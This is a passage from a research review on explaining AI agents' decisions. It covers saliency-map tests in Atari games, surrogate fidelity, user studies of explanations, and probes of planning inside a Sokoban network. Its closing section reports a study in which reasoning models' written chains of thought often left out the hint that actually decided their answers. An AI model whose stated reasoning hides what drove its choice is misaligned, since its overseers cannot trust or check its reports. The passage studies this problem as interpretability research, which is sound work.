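Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that decide in readable steps. The agent receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as distances and speeds, and picks an action with a decision tree extracted by VIPER. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball had a correlation above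 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the tree agents and ordinary neural network agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

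The maps did mark the opponent's paddle, so they weren't strictly wrong. But they were equally consistent with an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the paddle, and most people would assume that the agent follows the ball. Hiding the opponent also produces a screen that wasn't in the networks' training, which could itself have disrupted their play. Delfosse and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they regard those results as further evidence against the maps. They also removed the opponent from the tree agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play with or without a visible opponent.

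Greydanus and colleagues had given a different explanation for why their own Pong agent seemed to ignore the ball. Both conclusions may be right, since the agents were different, but only Delfosse and colleagues tested theirs by changing the game.

### What researchers concluded from saliency maps

Checks of this kind used to be rare. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain learned agents. They went through 90 papers that cited the work behind four types of map, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them:

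| What the researchers did with the map | Claims |
|---|---|
| Treated the marked areas as what the agent focuses on | 46 |
| Also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour | 40 |
| Also gave additional or more direct evidence | 3 |

One of the three claims with more evidence rested on maps from several runs of the game. For the other two, researchers changed the picture and watched how the agent responded.

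Some of the claims were too vague to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues also suspect that researchers see what they expect. People understand video games in terms of objects and intentions, so they may assume that a marked patch corresponds to an object the network recognises, and that a pattern of patches corresponds to a strategy such as aiming.

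They recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent a certain thing, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. They have to change the game itself because blurring pixels, as many saliency methods do, produces pictures the game would never show, and the network's response to them may mean little. The change also has to leave the relevant concept intact. For example, a tunnel through a wall of bricks is still a tunnel if the whole wall moves sideways.

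### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents trained with one standard algorithm. They used Toybox, a collection of Atari games in which researchers can set every detail of the situation, and made three types of map for each test.

The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular explanation of strong agents is that they open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the saliency maps marked the tunnel strongly. If the agent recognised tunnels, the marking should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was.

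This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent may still have learned to use tunnels only where it usually made them.

The other two claims came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

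- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the kind of change. But the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original in every case. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it gave almost no indication of how the agent used it.

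The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the link between distance and saliency was weak at best. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for all five enemies were near zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses but not enough to establish them. Their three case studies on two games show that a plausible interpretation can fail in several ways. This is enough to support the recommendation to test each interpretation, but not to estimate how often the maps mislead. Beylier and colleagues follow this advice in their experiments with recoloured bricks.

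### Testing the maps automatically

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object that Atrey's approach needs people to formulate and check every hypothesis. They compared five saliency methods automatically, using 1,000 states from each of four games.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change greatly as the network loses what it learned. Most of the maps did, but those made by Greydanus's method changed little when only the output layer, which affects the decision most directly, was random. When Huber and colleagues counted only changes in the chosen action's score, instead of changes in all the actions' scores, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

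In another test, they hid the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map marked as most important. If the map was right, the agent's original choice should have regained its value quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. Some did best when the hidden pixels were black, and others when they were random noise. The ranking also depended on whether the researchers measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action. With noise and the advantage measure, random maps initially beat all five methods on two of the games, although adjusting the settings of two methods improved their results.

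A faithfulness score partly reflects the design of the test. This matters for XRL because, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly measure fidelity by removing whatever the explanation identifies as critical and checking how far the agent's performance drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists choices that affect tests of this kind, including the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them.

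### Why a matching surrogate isn't enough

Surrogates raise the same problem. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, where the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original, from internal fidelity, where it decides in the same way. External fidelity doesn't guarantee internal fidelity. In the hospital, on every trip, a tree that uses the badge would give the same output as the network that uses the clock, but the wrong reason for it.

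*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined this with language models, using open models as stand-ins for closed ones that researchers can't inspect. Even when two models made similar predictions or had similar internal mechanisms, they did not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input. The paper recommends validating a surrogate at the level where researchers intend to use it. This principle should apply to learned policies too, even if the measurements don't. A tree that chooses the same actions as the network can predict its behaviour, but it can explain the network's reasons only if it also responds in the same way when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, for example when the robot is given a badge in the afternoon.

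### Checking an explanation against the policy

Language models make this more urgent because they can turn uncertain evidence into a confident explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested a remedy called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's decision, splits it into separate claims, and tests the doubtful ones on the agent's policy. For example, if the draft says that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and rerun the policy. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

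The researchers trained three agents in Crafter, a game about survival and toolmaking, with different rewards: one favoured diamonds, one favoured large inventories, and one lost reward for attacking monsters. Knowing how people usually play was therefore not enough to explain what a particular agent did. For each of 41 questions, another language model derived five predictions from the explanation about what the agent would do in changed situations. Running the policy showed which were right:

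| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of explanation tools, without a language model | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 17–18% | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general request to reflect on the draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

The fluency of an explanation did not indicate whether it was faithful. A test that could prove the explanation wrong helped, but asking the language model to reconsider its answer made almost no difference.

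The comparison somewhat favours FAX, though, because the benchmark scores claims the same way FAX checks them, by editing the situation and running the policy. The predictions also depend on the content of each explanation, so a cautious explanation may face easier tests. The result mainly supports predictions, since an explanation can correctly predict what the agent would do without iron and still be wrong about why.

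### Planting the cause

The surest way to test a history is to know the answer beforehand, because the researchers put it there. Greydanus and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained agents on frames with hidden hints. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out a fuller procedure for programs that classify text:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a certain word that determines the correct label.
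2. Insert it into some of the training examples and label them accordingly.
3. Train one model on this data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model really relies on the shortcut.
5. Test whether the saliency method ranks the shortcut as the most important part of the text.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave four Ms. Pac-Man agents different goals. They rewarded one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and a fourth for losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify each agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to ask about goals. An agent may take thousands of actions, so predicting the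 next one reveals little about its larger purpose.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The description of rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, whose expected rewards were the only negative ones. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. That doesn't prove the maps were unfaithful, because they may have marked the right pixels and people may have misread them.

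A planted reward is also weaker than a planted cause, because an agent can earn the reward by relying on something nobody intended. The agents of Delfosse and colleagues, for example, earned their reward for winning at Pong while relying on the opponent's paddle. In step 4, researchers therefore have to confirm that the agent uses the cause they planted.

A decisive test would use two agents that behave alike for different reasons. Researchers could train one hospital robot to rely on the badge and another to rely on the clock, and confirm the difference by giving each a badge in the afternoon. They would then apply every method to an ordinary trip. A planning model would justify the route equally well for both robots, which is acceptable if the explanation is meant only to justify the route. But a method meant to give the robot's reasons should produce a different explanation for each robot.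 If post-hoc methods could reliably tell such pairs apart, Langley would have much less reason to exclude opaque policies.

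## Who the explanation is for and how its success is judged

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on the explainee, the person who receives it, and on what that person wants to do with it. A printout of every weight in the learned hospital robot's neural network would faithfully describe how it chose the hall. An engineer might find a use for the printout, but the user waiting for the parcel would not.

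### Three explainees in planning

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explainee. The end user works with the planner or is affected by its plans, like the person waiting for the parcel. The domain designer writes the planning model, and the algorithm designer develops the planner. The two designers may have no expertise in common. For example, someone who uses a planner to design a chatbot may know nothing about search algorithms.

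A plan may puzzle end users because they can't compute as much as the planner or because they have false beliefs about the task. Rival plans, causal chains and abstractions help with the first problem, and model reconciliation helps with the second. According to the survey, domain designers need help only with the first, because they built the planning model themselves. Algorithm designers need to see what the search did, for example in an interactive picture of the search tree.

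In the hospital, the user needs to hear that the corridor door requires a badge. The manager who entered the building's map may want to know why the planner has found no route since yesterday's changes, and the planner's developer may want to know why the search took ten minutes.

Model reconciliation can also apply to domain designers, although the survey marks it "n/a" for them. If the manager types in the wrong hours, they may still believe that the map shows the badge desk as open. Their mental model then differs from the planning model, just as a user's might. The same survey describes a tool that uses model reconciliation to help designers work out why their own model has no solution.

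### Audiences for learned policies and explainable agents

A learned policy has no domain designer in this sense. The closest counterpart is the person who writes the reward function, and XRL has sometimes helped that person. For example, Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to discover that their Ms. Pac-Man agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Many XRL papers don't choose a specific audience. Saulières urges researchers to consider end users, "whether the end-users are domain experts, developers or lay persons", which covers almost everyone. Gyevnar and Towers, in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often call an explanation successful without testing it on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. They distinguish between debugging and teaming. Developers use explanations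 to debug an agent before release or after something has gone wrong. People who share a task with the agent use them to work with it, for example to avoid getting in its way.

Researchers can easily test one audience and draw conclusions about another. Towers and colleagues designed their study of four Ms. Pac-Man agents to simulate debugging, but they recruited crowd workers, selected by country, first language and schooling. The workers did poorly with saliency maps, but a developer who knows how the agent works might still find the maps useful.

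Research on explainable agency usually starts with the audience for the explanation. Langley and colleagues had in mind a supervisor debriefing a military robot, and later examples include people who ride in self-driving cars or share a kitchen with a robot. These people have to rely on the agent or hold it to account but can't inspect its program, so they need its reasons in everyday terms.

These lists can be checked against an outside source, IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard that sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. The planning survey has no obvious place for an inspector certifying the hospital robot or a patient who meets it in the hall. Explainable agency comes closest to serving accident investigators, who need a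 record of what the robot believed and decided. For users, the higher levels require a system to explain its latest action, answer "what would you do if" questions and, at level 5, adapt its explanations to the user. A system could have all these functions and still leave its users confused, so researchers also need to measure what people learn from them.

### Five ways to measure success

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish the quality of an explanation on paper from users' satisfaction, trust and understanding, and from how well people and the AI perform together. Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict what the agent will do. For the hospital robot, the measures might look like this:

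| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computed properties (size, completeness, fidelity) | Count the facts in the explanation, or check it against the policy | Doesn't show whether anyone can use the explanation |
| Prediction | Ask which route the robot will take if it has a badge | People may learn this just by watching |
| Task performance | Time the deliveries that a nurse and the robot make together | May improve for other reasons |
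| Satisfaction | Ask users to rate the explanation | People may like an explanation that misleads them |
| Trust | Ask users whether they would rely on the robot | The robot may not deserve it |

Computed properties are the easiest to measure because they need no participants. One set that Saulières describes consists of the performance lost when a surrogate replaces the agent, the surrogate's simplicity, the number of features in the explanation, and its stability. Such measures can rule out bad explanations, since a surrogate that often disagrees with the agent is useless, but they can't show that an explanation that scores well helps anyone.

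Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. For debugging, participants could predict the agent's next action, its next subgoal or its overall goal, or identify what would have to change for it to act differently. But the next action may be easy to guess, researchers don't agree on what counts as a subgoal, and testing goals requires several agents trained with different rewards. The tests also limit what an explanation can contain. For instance, a counterfactual explanation would give away the answer to the last test. For teaming, researchers could measure the team's score or count how often its members obstruct one another.

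### Satisfaction without understanding

People can become more satisfied with an explanation without understanding more, because they are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Someone who rates an explanation as helpful has usually not had to use it yet, so they haven't noticed the gaps in what they understand. Mueller and colleagues warn that giving people more explanatory material may only make a system seem more trustworthy.

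An explanation can also be clear but useless for the question at hand. "The robot will now take the hall" is easy to follow, but doesn't help anyone predict tomorrow's route. Towers and colleagues compared this kind of statement, which describes an agent's next action, with videos from the agent's training. Participants rated their understanding about the same with each (3.50 for the statement and 3.56 for the videos, on a five-point scale), but identified the agent's goal almost twice as often with the videos. With a description of expected rewards, their accuracy was second highest, but they rated their understanding lowest (3.01).

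Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy when the explanation was poor. With the next-action statement, they were confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were right, hardly better than guessing. With the videos, about 57% of the confident answers were right. Ratings alone would have made the statement and the videos seem almost equally good.

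How people rate an explanation also depends on when they are asked. In a 2020 study by Alam that Mueller and colleagues describe, explanations of single decisions by a simulated diagnosis system improved people's immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected their final judgements of understanding.

Another problem with measuring trust is that more of it isn't always better. Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a good outcome, because people then know what not to leave to the machine. An explanation that made users trust the clock-following hospital robot more would do harm. A useful study of trust therefore needs an agent that is sometimes wrong.

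Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, ran such a study with a simulated self-driving car. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a clue that participants had learned to recognise, such as a mention of the weather. The 30 participants as a group liked sentences most and made the fewest mistakes with them, but individuals did not always prefer the format they used best. Because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and planted the clues, the study shows how easily people spot a known warning sign in each format, and real explanations of bad advice may not contain one.

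### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

An experiment with 124 students shows how far these measures can diverge. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reported the first results in 2019, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gave a fuller analysis. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course.

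Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. On each turn, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of four areas. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. There were four groups:

- The control group saw only the game and the score.
- The saliency group also saw maps of which objects and properties, such as size or health, had most influence on the agent's values.
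- The rewards group saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each action.
- The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

The agent made 14 decisions. Each time, participants predicted what it would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

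The group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). To separate the effects of the two kinds of explanation, the researchers compared everyone who had seen the reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps found no significant difference (p = 0.086).

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group. This doesn't mean that both together were significantly better than the bars alone. About half of the people who saw maps also saw the bars, so the figure of 0.086 doesn't test maps alone either. That half also had up to four rows of maps, while the saliency group had one.

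The bars did help people notice a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for attacking its friends, although it never attacked them when it had another option. This prediction was left over from training, when the agent sometimes acted at random. Only eight people noticed the flaw, all of whom had seen the bars. People who had seen the maps seemed better at noticing that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, but the evidence for this is weak. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned it had seen the maps, and seven or eight would be expected by chance.

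### Too much to take in

People who saw the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). On three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both the bars and the maps made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one of these, a participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, whether each target was a friend, and the targets' health, and chose wrongly, while a control participant correctly assumed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

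Another participant who received both explanations wrote, "It was confusing all around to figure out the main factor". On every decision, this group needed more extra time, relative to the control group, than the saliency and rewards groups did combined. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Explanations were most useful when the agent did something odd. In one case, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of participants wrongly predicted the agent's move, many because they expected it to stop the tank. The agent got no reward for destroying tanks, so it attacked something else. Most of the participants who predicted this correctly had seen the reward bars. On four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group was right without any explanation. No group did best on every decision, and none improved during the session.

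So the group that was significantly better than the control group at describing the agent was worse at predicting some of its moves. A study that used only one of these measures could have reported either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the measure. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people can get help with odd cases and skip it in easy ones. Their game had only four possible targets and a time limit on every decision, so the results may differ for an agent that people work with for months.

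### How many papers test explanations on people

Three surveys of XRL found user studies in almost the same share of papers. Saulières found them in 55 of 238 papers (23%), and a 2024 survey by Milani and others, cited by Towers and colleagues, found them in 16 of 74 (22%). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found them in 12 of 49 (24%). The samples overlap, but these figures show no sign that user testing has become more common.

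User studies may be somewhat more common in XAIP. The summary table in the 2020 planning survey marks 13 of 33 papers (39%) as having them, though some of these papers are about reinforcement learning and the survey was too short to cover the whole field. A rate for explainable agency would be hard to compare with these rates, because many of the best-known papers on BDI agents are user studies. However, those studies mostly ask people for ratings, so they rarely test understanding.

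*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a much lower figure, 0.7%, for explainable AI as a whole. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", then read the 253 papers they found. The true rate is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "study" and so could have missed papers that mentioned only a "user study". Still, 46% of the relevant papers the search found contained no human evaluation.

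### Does an explainer need a model of its listener?

If different people need different explanations, the explainer has to fit the explanation to the person. The three communities disagree about whether this requires an explicit model of the listener. Model reconciliation depends on one, but model restriction and most XRL methods don't use one. Mueller and colleagues favour user models and find it remarkable that most explainable systems give everyone the same explanation.

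*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* provides some of the better evidence for modelling the listener. Participants played a warehouse operator who meets a robot in a corridor and asks what it is doing. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot described more and more of its plan, and participants guessed its goal. The plans averaged about nine actions. When the robot chose what to say based on how much it would inform the listener, participants could guess the goal early. When it followed a fixed order instead, it had to describe half the plan to be as effective under one order and almost all of it under the other. Timing explanations to the user's expectations also helped in the Mars rover study by Zakershahrak and colleagues.

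Other recent systems adapt to something simpler than beliefs. In a second study by Silva and colleagues, the driving assistant used each person's preferences and mistakes to learn which explanation format suited them. People made significantly fewer mistakes with this assistant than with one that chose formats at random or one that followed only their preferences. But random choice is a weak baseline when one format is best on average, so a harder test is to compare the adaptive assistant with one that gives everyone sentences.

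*Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a system in which a language model adapts explanations of plans to AI experts, domain experts or people who are neither. Understanding tended to rise after the adaptation, but domain experts became less accepting of some explanations, especially of their format. People asked to judge which kind of reader an explanation was meant for were right 50% of the time in a construction task and 62% in an agricultural one. This is better than chance but suggests that many of the adapted explanations were not very distinctive.

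*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) comes closer to modelling beliefs. Its system stores what a user already knows and passes this to a language model, which adjusts how detailed the explanation is. The system used the stored knowledge well in tests, but the researchers left its effect on users for a later study.

The main argument against using an explicit mental model is that the explanation's content comes from the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the mental model only helps to filter out what the user doesn't need to hear. Users can do some of this filtering themselves by asking questions, as they did in Krarup's studies. Mueller and colleagues also suggest letting users request explanations, because predicting when an explanation will be relevant may be hard for an algorithm.

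Evidence on whether users' backgrounds matter is mixed. In the strategy game, experience with games or engineering helped people describe the agent when they had no reward bars, but made little difference when they did. A good explanation may therefore reduce the need to adapt it to each user. Towers and colleagues report that no single participant characteristic, such as age or knowledge of AI, predicted accuracy, but together the characteristics accounted for 22% of the variation. Neither result settles whether explanations should be adapted to users, because we can't infer what people believe about the task from their background alone.

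Relying on questions can also fail, because people who don't realise they are wrong may not ask. If the hospital user sees the robot take the hall and wrongly concludes that the corridor is closed, they have no reason to ask about it. Lay users in the pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues also often struggled to think of questions. The evidence so far supports adapting explanations to the listener, but doesn't show that the robot needs an explicit model of the listener to do so.

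An experiment could decide this by giving participants different false beliefs about the hospital. Some would think that the corridor door is unlocked, others that fetching a badge takes one minute, and others that crowds slow down the hall. They would watch the robot make deliveries and receive one of four kinds of help:

1. the same full explanation for everyone
2. answers to their own questions, from a robot that keeps no model of their beliefs
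3. corrections based on a model of their beliefs, which the robot has to infer from what they say and do
4. corrections based on another participant's model

The third and fourth groups would receive equally long explanations, so any difference between them would come from how well the explanation fits the listener. Afterwards, everyone would predict, without help, the robot's routes in new situations, including some where the old false belief leads to the wrong answer. If the third group did best for the same time and effort, an explicit model would be worth building. If the second group did just as well, it would be enough for robots to answer questions.

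## Whether the three aims stay separate when agents learn to plan

The division between the three communities depends on assuming that planners have plans, that learned policies don't, and that an agent's reasons are symbols its program stores. Some older systems already mixed planning and learning. In three that Saulières lists, a planner arranges the main steps and the agent learns how to carry out each one. XAIP methods can still explain the planner's part. Two other kinds of agent are harder to place. Some networks trained by reinforcement learning form plans in their internal activations, although nobody gave them a planning model. Language-model agents write plans in words, act by a learned policy, and answer questions about their reasons.

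### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent learned from 250 million moves without an explicit model of the game. Its network is a DRC, a type Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. DRC agents play better with extra time before they move, which suggests that they plan, but complicated learned habits might also produce this improvement.

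Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To find such sequences, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto each square, and in which direction it will next push a box off that square. The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never.

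They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the answers. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe gives each answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe learns the weights wₖ from examples, which came from 3,000 games. Similar probes that saw the board instead of the network's memory did far worse. The memory therefore held information about future moves that a simple probe could not work out from the board.

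The answers for all the squares together usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network started on an obvious route and replaced it when the route was impossible. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. The decoded paths matched what the agent later did more closely the longer it waited.

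### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. Adding a probe's weights to the memory for a square,

g′ = g + wₖ,

pushes the network towards the answer k for that square. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

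| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These interventions provide the direct evidence that most claims about saliency maps lacked, but they have weaknesses. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. They also repeated the "never" signal at every step, so it may have worked partly by making nearby squares unattractive. But in the examples they show, the whole decoded route changed, not just the next step. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

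Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a similar Sokoban network without probes. They inspected its 96 channels, which are the numbers each layer stores for every square, and found that 59 represented future movements. For example, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

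Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the behaviour.

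They traced how the network builds a plan:

1. Boxes, targets and the agent itself start short path segments on the squares next to them.
2. Learned connections extend each segment square by square, and turn it when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can replace it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

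These connections, which the network learned from reward alone, contain part of a transition model because they represent where each move leads and which moves are impossible.

The network's stored paths contain no measure of length. The network extends every path at a limited speed, so a shorter path usually connects box and target first and then blocks the competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, the natural explanation of a short route is that the agent chose it to save points. That explanation would justify the route and usually predict the next one correctly, but it would be wrong about how the network chose.

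A network can also form a plan and not follow it. Earlier work by Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper on the same network, found that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. An explanation of a move based on the line found inside the network might therefore describe a line that the network did not follow.

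### Recovering a model that nobody wrote

A decoded plan shows what an agent is about to do, but not why another plan would be worse. If researchers could read "hall" from the learned hospital robot's activations before it set off, the user would still not know about the badge. XAIP methods get such facts from a planning model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains such a model. Their agent accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals. Its chance of reaching any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

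|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Longer goals reduce the error, and more frequent failures increase it. The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. A capable agent will tend to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities.

In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the model with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but the estimates are less accurate when agents act at random.

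The theorem doesn't cover the learned hospital robot, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate results need not contain a model. The proof doesn't show that agents that do contain a model use it to plan. The method recovers how the world works, which may differ from what the agent "believes". An explanation based on the recovered model could therefore only justify a route, as in XAIP.

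Finding a plan inside a network has required experts, but AI agents can now do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents the Sokoban network and Bush's research question, without the results or internet access. On average, the group recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It did best at finding representations of future moves and worse at interventions, and it missed that the network searches from both ends. The models are newer than Bush's paper and may have been trained on it, so the score could overstate how much they would find in an unfamiliar network.

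### Agents that write their plans down

A language-model agent produces text, and some of that text triggers actions such as a web search or a robot's movement. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two ways reinforcement learning improves such an agent's planning. Training can produce a function that guides a separate search algorithm, or it can change how the language model writes plans. In the second case, the plan is an output of the learned policy.

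*Plan Before Search* (2026) describes agents that split a question into ordered sub-questions before they search for information, so that later searches don't drift from the original question. Some models, such as the small Qwen2.5-3B-Base, learned to write these plans through reinforcement learning alone.

Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot. Before setting off, it writes: "I have no badge, so the corridor would take 9 minutes. The hall takes 6, so I'll take the hall." The 10:00 entry in the BDI robot's log looks similar, but it records the comparison of stored options that the BDI program used to choose. The language model produced both the text and the choice, and the text may have had little influence on the choice.

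### Testing whether written reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The models are old by now, but the result shows that a detailed chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

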